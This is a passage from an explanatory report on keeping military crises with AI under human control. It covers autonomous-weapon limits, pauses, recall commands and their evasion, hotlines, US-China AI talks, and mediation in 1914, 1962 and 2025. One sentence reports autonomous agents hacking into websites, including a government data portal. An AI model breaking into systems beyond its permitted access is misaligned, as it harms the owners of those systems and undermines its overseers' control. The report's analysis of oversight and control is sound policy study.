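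It also helps to ask for options that the government could reverse within a day, and how to reverse each one. Payne's models could choose concessions but never did, so a user cannot count on a model to suggest such options unprompted. The user should ask how the opponent would probably respond to each option, including doing nothing, since the Taiwan game shows that a mild option can also go wrong. If the crisis began with an accident, the user should ask for a draft message that says so plainly.

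Models probably give better advice on some questions than on others. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked models about the 2026 Iran war at 11 moments in its first days, giving them only what was public at the time. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political signals among many parties. An official might therefore give more weight to a model's estimate of how long fuel supplies will last than to its interpretation of a foreign leader's speech.

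Finally, human advisers should write down their recommendations before they see the model's, so that the two can be compared fairly. A leader can then spend the remaining time on the points where they disagree, although disagreement doesn't show which is right. In the Taiwan game, GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication that the human committee had not considered, and the members said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas. A model can also play the opponent while people practise their response. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI-run Russian team pressured human players representing NATO countries.

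In the worked table's border crisis, officials had ten hours to choose a response, and all these checks together might take one or two hours. A president with three minutes to answer a missile warning has no time for any of them. A model should have no part in that decision unless someone has tested it beforehand with prompts that state the deadline.

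## Halting machine-speed exchanges and reaching the other side

In the worked table's drone exchange, the shot came after two minutes, but people needed ten to prevent it, so any limit on the aircraft had to be set beforehand. When officials have hours, they can choose a careful first response and call the other side, but the call helps only if someone with authority answers.

### Limits set in advance

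A *geographic limit* confines an autonomous weapon to a set area, such as a square of sea 20 kilometres wide, outside which it cannot fire. This keeps the weapon away from the other side's coast. It can also keep the weapon in conditions that its designers have tested. AI weapons are unreliable in unfamiliar environments, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). However, an enemy who works out where the boundary lies can shelter just beyond it. The limit also doesn't protect a ferry that sails into the square, and it fails if false satellite-navigation signals mislead the weapon about its position.

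A *time limit* disarms the weapon after a set period, such as 30 minutes. It also backs up the geographic limit. A drone that flies at 120 kilometres an hour can travel only about 60 kilometres in that time, so it can't attack anything farther than that from where its operators activated it, even if false signals have misled it. A time limit doesn't prevent mistakes made before it expires. It also forces operators to launch drones more often and lets targets that appear after the 30 minutes escape.

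A *cap on automatic response* limits how much force machines may use before a person approves more. If each of ten patrol drones may fire two missiles on its own authority, the group will fire at most 20 before people intervene, however badly the exchange goes. An enemy can use up this allowance with cheap decoys and then launch its real attack. Commanders can reduce that risk by capping only fire at ships, crewed aircraft and land targets, while leaving interceptors free to shoot down incoming missiles. Caps also fail when many groups fire, because 30 such groups may launch 600 missiles while each stays within its limit, and the enemy will take that for a major offensive.

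Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, borrows a related safeguard, *containment*, from nuclear forces. It limits how much of the force any one command node can reach, so a hacked or faulty node can misuse only part of it. This protection is weak if every unit runs the same software, because one flaw could affect them all.

A *default pause* makes the machines wait unless a person tells them to continue. If the drones on both sides waited ten more minutes before firing, *T* would rise from two minutes to 12, and the window would go from minus eight minutes to plus two. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which drew the comparison with the flash crash, proposes a pause for whole armed forces. Software would combine the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons into an escalation score. If the score rose too fast, autonomous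 weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would suspend or scale back attacks. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

An aggressor could exploit such a pause by taking territory slowly enough to keep the score low. The Center suggests a score that also counts subtler aggression, and rules that let defenders respond in proportion. It accepts that defenders may suffer short-term defeats if this keeps a skirmish from becoming a war. An aggressor might also deliberately trigger the pause right after a successful first strike, to delay retaliation. Each side would calculate the score from its own data, so one might pause when the other saw no reason to.

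A *recall command* orders weapons already in the field to stop or return. It barely reduces their effectiveness, since it changes nothing until commanders use it. But somebody has to decide to send it, so in the drone exchange it would arrive after the first shot and could prevent only later ones. It also fails if the enemy jams the link. Designers therefore have to choose whether a weapon that loses contact stops, which lets the enemy disarm it by jamming, or carries on, which means nobody can call it back.

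An enemy who could forge a recall command could switch off an entire force, so weapons need to check cryptographically that an order is genuine. Torges calls this integrity of command, and expects commanders to welcome both it and containment because they protect commanders' own control. But commanders often resist safeguards that require a second party to approve their orders, so they would probably also resist a cap that only another headquarters can lift.

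The strictest limit is to have a person approve every shot, but the war in Ukraine shows how many operators can be lost that way. *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 Cipher Brief article that shares its title with the older wargame study, describes a brigade that reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week. Ukraine's defence minister wants to take operators off the battlefield and ultimately make drones fully autonomous.

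Approval also loses its value when targets arrive faster than people can review them. If 20 drones each find a possible target every two minutes, the person supervising them has an average of six seconds for each decision. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). A record of how long reviewers took and how often they refused would be better evidence.

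### When only one side pauses

The Center warns that if nothing stops the machines on all sides, human involvement may only delay escalation. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, raises the military objection that when an opponent has removed people from the decision, a human review step can be a structural disadvantage as well as a safeguard.

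In the drone exchange, a pause by one side leaves *T* at two minutes, because the other side's aircraft can still fire, but it delays the second shot. The side that pauses may lose a drone at minute two and hold its reply until minute 12, giving its people ten minutes to find out what happened and contact the other government. That loss may be acceptable for an uncrewed aircraft, but not for a crewed ship with a missile on its way.

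The value of a pause also depends on how likely an encounter is to be an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one approach in 100 is an attack in peacetime, and that a drone that doesn't pause wrongly fires on 5 per cent of harmless approaches. Over 100 approaches, a force whose drones pause loses at most one drone and prevents about five wrongful attacks. In a war, if 80 approaches in 100 are attacks, the same force may lose 80 drones and prevent only one wrongful attack. Armed forces therefore have good reason to use long pauses in peacetime and short ones, or none, in war. Switching between the two settings is then dangerous, and a senior person should have to order it.

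Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggests a mutual peacetime limit in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by American and Chinese experts. Both countries would promise that a person must authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when one side's aircraft intercept the other's aircraft or its ships follow the other's ships. Waiting for a person to decide does the least harm in these encounters.

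Mutual limits are hard to verify. In the 1980s a treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this case with AI, where no comparable measurement reveals what software will do. Kahl adds that outsiders can hardly tell which drones or satellites use AI. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, told the South China Morning Post that a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. He suggested that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. Such a moratorium would also be hard to verify.

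A government can also announce a limit without waiting for a treaty. This makes its behaviour easier to interpret but helps an attacker plan. The government could announce that its drones hold their fire on first contact, which would calm a nervous opponent, while keeping secret how many missiles each group may fire. It should also make clear that it will respond after the pause to any attack made during it, so an attacker would only delay the response by ten minutes.

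The objection to pausing is strongest in cyber conflict. The Cipher Brief article cites a tracker of how soon attackers exploit a software flaw after its disclosure. The average time fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits for approval before disconnecting infected computers may well be too late. Disconnecting one's own computers does not harm the attacker's country, but striking back at its networks may. A rule can let the machine disconnect computers at once and require a person to approve a counterattack.

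### Choosing a first response to an ambiguous warning

Leaders often have to respond to a warning before they understand it. When China held its Joint Sword-2024A exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could not be sure whether it was a political signal, coercion or preparation for war. Dennis Phua uses this case in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Phua observes that people need less confidence to take a precaution than to interpret an event, and that a precaution can change the situation they are trying to interpret. They may then react to a response that they caused themselves. Faster AI warnings add to the pressure to act before understanding the situation, even when the warnings are accurate.

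Phua proposes four questions to ask before acting on such a warning. Is the response visible to others? Can the government reverse it if new information changes the assessment? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow later options before anyone is confident about what is happening?

Suppose software reports landing ships loading in a rival's port. Analysts think an exercise is more likely than an invasion of a disputed island, but they also think an invasion could begin in 48 hours. The government could recall its crews from leave and fuel its warships in port, or it could order the warships to the island as soon as they are ready.

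| | Prepare the ships in port | Send the ships to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Visible? | Slightly: satellites may pick up fuel trucks | Yes, within hours |
| Reversible? | Yes, within a day | The ships can turn back, but it may look like a retreat |
| Creates commitments? | Hardly any | Yes, to protect the ships and perhaps to stay |
| Narrows later options? | No | Yes: the ships are no longer available elsewhere and may meet the rival's forces |

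Preparing quietly also gives the analysts more time. If the ships need 12 hours to get ready and 20 hours to sail, a government that does nothing at first must decide by hour 16 (48 − 32). If it prepares them at once, it can wait until hour 28 (48 − 20) before ordering them to sail. The analysts gain 12 hours, but some crew members lose leave and some maintenance is postponed.

The quiet option has drawbacks too. It does not deter the rival, who is not meant to notice it. If the rival does notice, hidden preparations may look more threatening than announced ones. Phua acknowledges that delay can be unacceptably risky in some crises. The four questions have no weights, so they cannot settle the choice by themselves. If the landing ships put to sea at hour 27, sending the warships may be right even though it does badly on every question.

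Phua wants crisis procedures to distinguish internal alerts, reversible readiness, visible military movements, public signals and commitments to allies. A standing order could let a duty officer raise an internal alert or prepare forces in port, but reserve the other steps for ministers. The duty officer could then act within minutes without committing the country to anything.

### Who answers a hotline

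A crisis hotline is a communication line that two governments set up in advance so they can reach each other quickly. In the time budget, it shortens *r* but not the other side's deliberation, which is part of *e*.

Beijing suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have had only limited contact through it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take calls from American officials about the Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who explains such silences much as the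 Quincy Institute does, saying that the leadership must first agree on a response. She adds that this may take days or longer, and that junior officers have no power to take the initiative.

The silence in these cases was a political choice, so better equipment would not have ended it. If the other government in the border crisis needed 72 hours to respond instead of six, the chain would take 96 hours and the window would be zero. A hotline that cut *r* from four hours to zero would add only four hours to the window. But neither the Pelosi visit nor the balloon led to fighting, and Beijing might answer sooner if it feared an imminent attack. The two cases justify planning for silence, but they do not prove that it would last through a war scare.

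The governments could agree beforehand on a few messages that a duty officer may send without asking the leadership. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, on which one government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Under investigation" is the easiest to send, because the government admits no fault by sending it and may not know anything more in the first hour.

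A caller may also lie. A government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident to delay retaliation. Recipients will find a message more convincing if they can check part of it. For example, the caller could promise that every drone in the area will turn back by 2.20 p.m., and the recipient could then confirm on radar that they had.

The recipient must also know that the message is genuine, especially since AI can now imitate a voice. Kahl proposes that the two countries promise never to use AI to fake or manipulate each other's communications, and agree on how to verify text and voice. For text, the sender's equipment can sign the message digitally with a secret key. The recipient's equipment checks the signature in a fraction of a second, and the check fails if even one word has changed. For voice, the recipient can ask for a code agreed in advance, or hang up and call back on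 a known number, which takes a few minutes. These checks confirm who sent a message, but not whether it is true or whether the sender can control the forces involved.

In a crisis, written messages also give translators an exact text to work from, and officials can pass them on unchanged. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried text for reasons like these.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

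In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes these words from the White House and reports that the official Chinese summary echoed them. The statement does not mention the warnings and recommendations on which a leader would base that decision. It was unclear at the time whether further talks would follow. The last official dialogue on AI had taken place in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

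At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold the next AI talks in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* finds the two governments' statements similar, although the White House replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The leaders did not sign a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. Trump also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

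In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. It is meant to let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

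The governments also have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. Before the November meeting, the investor Stephen Wu pointed out that it could mean a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, it is unclear whether that would call for a warning, and whether the AI developer or the US government would have to give it.

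Bessent has worked on the AI dialogue with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both are economic officials. If their offices run the channel, a warning about a military drone would have to go from one side's armed forces through both countries' economic officials to reach the other side's armed forces. A direct military line would be faster for a clash at sea.

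The September summit also produced an agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", Xinhua reported in *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). A working group on the subject met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements. The memorandum was still being prepared in mid-November, and disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the talks, according to South China Morning Post sources cited by Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*.

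Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026 and reached an understanding on military AI, which Bessent described in a television interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the interview, one that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and the other that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

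The difference between these wordings matters most in the fastest conflicts. Under the broader one, a person would have to be involved whenever an autonomous weapon decides to fire. Under the narrower one, two drones could exchange fire over disputed water with nobody involved, because few people would call that a major operation. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean that an officer weighed the attack for an hour, pressed a button after six seconds, or approved a general plan the week before. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

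So an official who had to reach Beijing in a military emergency at the end of November 2026 would probably still have relied on the older lines. Contact between the American and Chinese armed forces had improved somewhat. In August 2026, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin, the head of China's Eastern Theatre Command, in Canada. UA.News describes their talks as the first in person at that level in two years. Commanders who have met may find it easier to call each other, but the Chinese commander would still need permission to answer.

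### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

Many of the ideas for filling these gaps come from a dialogue that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run since October 2019. The participants had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

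In their joint publication, Sisson asks which dangers the two countries should tackle first. The usual method multiplies an event's probability by its seriousness, but nobody has an accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-related military crisis is. The governments could instead count the foreseeable ways each type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the technology closest to military use. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant, favours starting with technology that is nearly ready while monitoring the rest, because an immature technology may advance suddenly.

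Several measures on Kahl's list would make an incident channel more useful. The two sides would draw up a shared catalogue of failures and incidents, and agree on what counts as an intentional, accidental or unauthorised disruption of the other's systems. They would adopt a standard procedure for communicating when an AI-enabled platform has unintended effects. They would also notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and share safety lessons afterwards. Sun adds joint crisis simulations, and technical checks within crisis channels to help distinguish a malfunction from a hostile act.

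Melanie Sisson and Jiang published further proposals in September 2026, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times reports that Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the term for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. Tsinghua CISS considers it unrealistic to remove AI from nuclear command altogether, and also recommends agreeing on red lines.

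The procedures on Kahl's list are probably easier to adopt than the red lines. A government that has just lost control of a drone wants the other side to understand its message, so it has a reason to follow an agreed format even if nobody checks. A ban on certain cyberattacks would require each side to give up an option that it could secretly keep. But a standard message helps only after something has gone wrong, while a red line that both sides respected would prevent some of the worst incidents.

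Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend permanent talks on AI incidents, drawing on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The two sides could also use regular meetings to arrange unannounced tests of the line. If the duty officer at the other end cannot send an authenticated "received, under investigation" within 15 minutes on a quiet day, planners should not count on getting one in a crisis.

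## Mediating a crisis that lasts days or weeks

A crisis that lasts days gives leaders time to answer a call, but they may not want to speak to an enemy who has just attacked them. A mediator can carry messages until they do. Mediators usually work through their tasks in a certain order, although urgent fighting may force them to do several at once.

The mediator first needs a channel to somebody on each side who can order the forces to stop, who may be a general rather than the foreign minister. Next, the mediator has to find out enough about what happened for both sides to discuss the same events. The mediator then asks for a pause, which commits nobody to a settlement and should be short enough for both sides to risk. If an attack is only hours away, the mediator has to ask for the pause before finding out what happened. The pause leaves time to find terms that let each leader stop without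 looking beaten, since a leader may otherwise prefer to fight on. Finally, somebody has to confirm that the firing has stopped and deal with the first violations.

### Thirty-seven days in 1914, thirteen in 1962

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Britain entered the resulting war 37 days later, on 4 August. For the first 25 of those days, mediators had almost nothing to negotiate over because Austria-Hungary kept its demands on Serbia secret. It obtained a promise of German support on 5 and 6 July, but waited to deliver the demands until the evening of 23 July, when the French president had left Russia, so that France and Russia could not easily agree on a response. Serbia had 48 hours to reply.

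On 26 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed a conference of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, but Germany turned it down. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Kaiser Wilhelm II then suggested that Austrian troops halt in Belgrade and hold it as security during talks, and Grey proposed something similar. This could have given Austria-Hungary a success to show and everyone else a pause. But on 30 July Russia ordered general mobilisation. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before the Russian army was ready, so German generals now saw each further day of talks as a day lost. On 1 August Wilhelm asked to send the army against Russia alone, and the chief of the general staff replied that nobody could improvise such a deployment. Outsiders therefore had only about seven of the crisis's 37 days in which they could usefully mediate.

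It is uncertain whether more days would have helped. Historians still dispute how much Berlin and Vienna wanted a war, and Austria-Hungary drafted its demands expecting Serbia to reject them.

President John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the crisis ended on 28 October. His advisers deliberated in secret for the first six days, and many moved from favouring an air strike to favouring a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, which left six days for dealing with Moscow, about as many as the diplomats had in 1914.

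Those six days could be used for mediation because Kennedy had chosen a slow measure, the blockade. Ships can stop or turn round without anybody dying, and Kennedy could tighten or relax the blockade in steps. An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers within minutes. The acting UN secretary-general, U Thant, first proposed that the Soviet Union stop its arms shipments and the United States suspend the blockade for two or three weeks. Kennedy would not suspend it while work on the missiles went on. U Thant then asked only that Soviet ships stay away from the blockade line and American ships avoid a confrontation, and both leaders agreed.

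The settlement let each side claim a gain. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Keeping the second promise secret protected Kennedy at home, but Khrushchev could not publicly claim it as a gain. Cuba refused to admit inspectors, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships for American aircraft to photograph.

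Slow measures did not remove the danger of an accident. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval and killed the pilot. Kennedy chose not to retaliate, and retaliation might have ended the negotiations that afternoon. The 1962 crisis also differed from the one in 1914 because two leaders could settle it, while in 1914 at least five governments had to agree and none of them feared nuclear war.

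### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, is the fullest reconstruction of what followed. The timeline below relies mainly on it and uses Indian time.

| Time | Event |
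|---|---|
| 7 May, soon after midnight | India strikes nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir |
| 7 May, within hours | Pakistan apparently shoots down several Indian aircraft |
| 6 to 8 May (US dates) | US Secretary of State Marco Rubio calls officials on both sides |
| 8 May, morning | India attacks Pakistani air defences after a night of Pakistani drones |
| 9 May, 9.30 p.m. | US Vice President JD Vance calls Prime Minister Narendra Modi |
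| 10 May, about 3 a.m. | India strikes Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's capital |
| 8 a.m. | News breaks that Pakistan has called a meeting of its nuclear command |
| By 8.30 a.m. | Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 9.15 a.m. | Pakistan's director of military operations rings his Indian counterpart, who does not pick up |
| By 11.30 a.m. | Rubio has spoken to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar |
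| 3.30 p.m. | The two directors agree on a ceasefire |
| 5.25 p.m. | President Donald Trump announces it |
| Within hours | Each side accuses the other of violations |

The ceasefire came about 87 hours after the first strike and 18 hours after Vance's call. The longest quiet period was the 15 days before the first strike, when most observers expected India to retaliate and were unsure only how. Outsiders therefore had ample warning, but they did not find an alternative that India would accept.

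The hotline between the two military headquarters worked throughout, but India and Pakistan were not always willing to use it. According to BusinessWorld's *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*, a Reuters reconstruction, India asked for a call on 7 May and Pakistan turned the request down until 10 May. When Pakistan called that morning, India waited four hours before its director took part in a brief conversation. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, gives a more positive account, in which both sides kept using the hotline. It adds that the officers could settle terms only after their political leaders had decided to stop.

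Disagreement about basic facts also drove the escalation. Pakistan publicly denied sending drones on the night of 7 May. India considered its attack on air defences the next morning a reply in kind, but the Pakistani public saw it as new and unprovoked. The denial had made the attack look worse, and Pakistan's government then had to answer it. A mediator might have eased the pressure to respond by showing both governments the same evidence of the drones, though Pakistan would have had to give up its denial.

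American officials became alarmed before the worst night of the crisis. On 8 May Vance said that the war was "fundamentally none of our business", but new intelligence changed Washington's view the next day. Vance called Modi more than five hours before the strike on Nur Khan and described a way out that Rubio thought Pakistan would accept. Modi was noncommittal and said that India would answer any Pakistani escalation more forcefully.

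In the BBC's *How backchannels and US mediators pulled India and Pakistan back*, Tanvi Madan of the Brookings Institution asks whether an earlier call, right after the first Indian strikes, could have prevented further escalation. By then, India had hit its targets and Pakistan was claiming to have shot down Indian jets, so both could have declared success. Clary also thinks that the fighting might have ended that day, but that Pakistan's leaders decided the downed aircraft were not enough to restore deterrence.

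### Who brought about the ceasefire

Nobody disputes that the two directors of military operations agreed on the ceasefire by telephone, but the governments disagree about why they were talking. According to *Modi to Trump* (Kapoor, 2025), Modi told Trump in June 2025 that there had been no American mediation and that the militaries had talked directly, at Pakistan's request. Pakistan's prime minister thanked Trump and said that the Pakistani military had responded to a call from the Indian side. Both statements about the calls can be true, since India asked to talk on 7 May and Pakistan asked on 10 May.

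The two sides also give opposite accounts of Rubio's message. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that Rubio had said the Indians were ready to stop. An Indian official said Rubio had told them the Pakistanis were ready to stop if India did too. Clary thinks Rubio may have presented the proposal to Pakistan as India's, which was defensible because India had said publicly that it would not escalate if Pakistan did not. Telling each side that the other is willing spares both from asking first, but either may later feel misled.

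Rubio announced that India and Pakistan would also hold talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site. India quickly denied having agreed to that. Since 1972 it has insisted on settling its disputes with Pakistan bilaterally, so it has a strong reason to play down outside help even when it has used it.

In Hindustan Times' *Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting* (2026), India's former defence chief, General Anil Chauhan, says that India had planned more waves of strikes and wanted to meet its military objectives before agreeing to a ceasefire. He thinks Pakistan sought one because it believed its own strikes had achieved their purpose. In ETV Bharat's *Trump Claims Again That Threat Of Tariffs Stopped India-Pak Conflict* (2026), Trump says that he threatened both countries with 300 per cent tariffs and that they stopped fighting a day later. India denies that trade came up.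 The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, claimed in December 2025 that Beijing had also mediated. A Pakistani spokesman quoted by Hussain agreed. Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom also urged restraint.

Most plausibly, Washington did the most to get the militaries talking, and the militaries worked out the practical details. The Wire reconciles the accounts in the same way. Rubio had spoken to Munir before Pakistan's director first rang India, which supports this reading. But both governments may already have wanted to stop. Each could tell its public that it had won, and McClafferty warns that such claims may push leaders to match or outdo these actions in the next crisis.

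Pakistan received unspecified American "assurances" that India would keep to the ceasefire, according to a source quoted by Egypt Independent, but nobody had arranged for monitors. When each side accused the other of violations that evening, no neutral observer could say who was right. The two directors spoke again on 12 May.

### Whether AI shortened the time for diplomacy

In ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni says that the Indian Army brought together 23 software applications and that AI shortened the kill chain, with a human in the loop. One model combined 26 years of data on Pakistani military movements with live feeds to predict where guns and missile units would be, and Sahni says it was 94 per cent accurate. Another program forecast the weather 48 hours ahead for long-range artillery. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge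 in Op Sindoor* (2025) also reports Sahni saying that such tools sped up decisions, but neither article gives a figure for the time saved.

*AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* (2026), an article by the researcher Saima Afzal, argues that AI-assisted detection and response shortened the time for deliberation in May 2025. Afzal mentions one phase in which rapid detection led to faster alerts, but does not identify the phase or the system. In Asia Times, Afzal infers from the 94 per cent figure that AI left less room for political judgment, but that figure measures how well the army located equipment, not how long ministers had to decide.

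The timeline gives little support to the claim. The long intervals came from political choices, such as India's 15 days of preparation, Pakistan's three-day refusal to take a call and India's four-hour delay on the last morning. Sahni was describing the army's systems, but the Indian Air Force said it carried out the air-base strikes of 10 May. The air force may have used AI too. If software had brought those strikes forward by six hours, Washington would have lost more than half the time it could otherwise have had after Vance's call. To find out whether software sped up the strikes, researchers would need records of when the target plans were ready and when leaders approved them.

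There is better evidence that AI made the facts harder to establish. McClafferty reports that people shared fabricated videos and audio clips of Indian officials apologising to Pakistan and of Pakistani leaders conceding defeat. Interviewees on both sides said the volume of contradictory reports made it hard to tell which sources were reliable. None of this shows that a fake changed a leader's decision.

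### The Israel-Iran ceasefire of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran early on 13 June 2025, and Iran answered with missiles that evening. Israel's attack stopped the United States and Iran from holding nuclear talks planned for 15 June in Oman. European foreign ministers met their Iranian counterpart, Abbas Araghchi, in Geneva on 20 June without result. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

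Iran's reply helped end the war. On 23 June it fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning, and nobody was hurt. This let Iran say it had hit back, while leaving Trump able to call the response weak, thank Iran for the warning and decline to retaliate. Hours later Trump announced a ceasefire that the United States and Qatar had proposed.

Accounts differ on who asked for mediation. Some say Iran urged Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Oman to press Trump, while others say Trump asked the emir of Qatar to approach Iran. Trump said both sides had come to him at almost the same time. The United States was an unusual mediator because it had bombed Iran the day before, but it could put pressure on Israel, and Qatar could communicate with Iran.

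The announcement left the ceasefire's starting time unclear. At 1.02 a.m. Israeli time, Trump posted that Iran would stop in about six hours and Israel 12 hours after that. Araghchi said that there was no agreement yet, but that Iran would stop if Israel did so by 4 a.m. in Tehran, or 3.30 a.m. in Israel. At 8.08 a.m. Israeli time, Trump posted that the ceasefire was in effect.

Both sides kept firing during the interval. Israel accused Iran of launching missiles at 7.06 a.m., about four minutes after Trump's six hours ran out, and two more at 10.25. Iran at first denied launching any missiles after the deadline and said Israel had continued striking until 9 a.m. Israeli jets were already on their way to retaliate when Trump pressed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to call them off. Israel hit a single radar station instead, and the ceasefire held until the war of February 2026.

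Most of that morning's quarrel was avoidable. A mediator should get both sides to accept one text with one stopping time, stated in a single time zone. The text should allow for missiles already in the air and name the person who will take complaints about violations, so that the injured side can call that person before it sends its aircraft.

### Evidence from hundreds of crises

Individual cases cannot show how much mediation usually helps, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Researchers have therefore compared mediated and unmediated crises in the International Crisis Behavior data. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues, 2003) found that mediated crises were more likely to end in an agreement and tended to leave less tension.

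*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (2006), by Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, compared three methods of mediation: carrying messages and hosting talks, proposing terms, and using rewards or threats. It found that rewards and threats were the most effective way to produce a formal agreement, while carrying messages and hosting talks were the most effective way to reduce tension lastingly.

Kyle Beardsley's *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) found that mediating a crisis made a new one less likely at first but more likely in the long run, especially when the mediator had used leverage. Beardsley's explanation is that outside pressure can make the parties keep a bargain they would otherwise abandon. When the pressure fades or their relative strength changes, the bargain no longer suits one of them.

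An example with invented numbers shows how mediation can help for years and still do harm later. Suppose the risk of a new crisis is a steady 1 per cent a month after an unmediated crisis. After a mediated one, it is 0.5 per cent a month for three years and 1.5 per cent a month after that. After five years, 58 per cent of the mediated pairs of states have had no new crisis, compared with 55 per cent of the unmediated pairs. After ten years, the figures are 23 per cent for the mediated pairs and 30 per cent for the unmediated. Mediation would therefore appear to help in a five-year study but not in a ten-year one.

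An American president imposed the Israel-Iran ceasefire partly by pressure, and it lasted eight months. This resembles Beardsley's pattern but is weak evidence for it, because the mediator joined the attack that ended the ceasefire.

All these comparisons have a selection problem because mediators do not enter crises at random. Suppose there are 100 hard crises and 100 easy ones, and mediation raises the chance of agreement by ten percentage points in both groups.

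| | Mediated | Agreements | Not mediated | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crises | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Easy crises | 10 | 8 (80%) | 90 | 63 (70%) |
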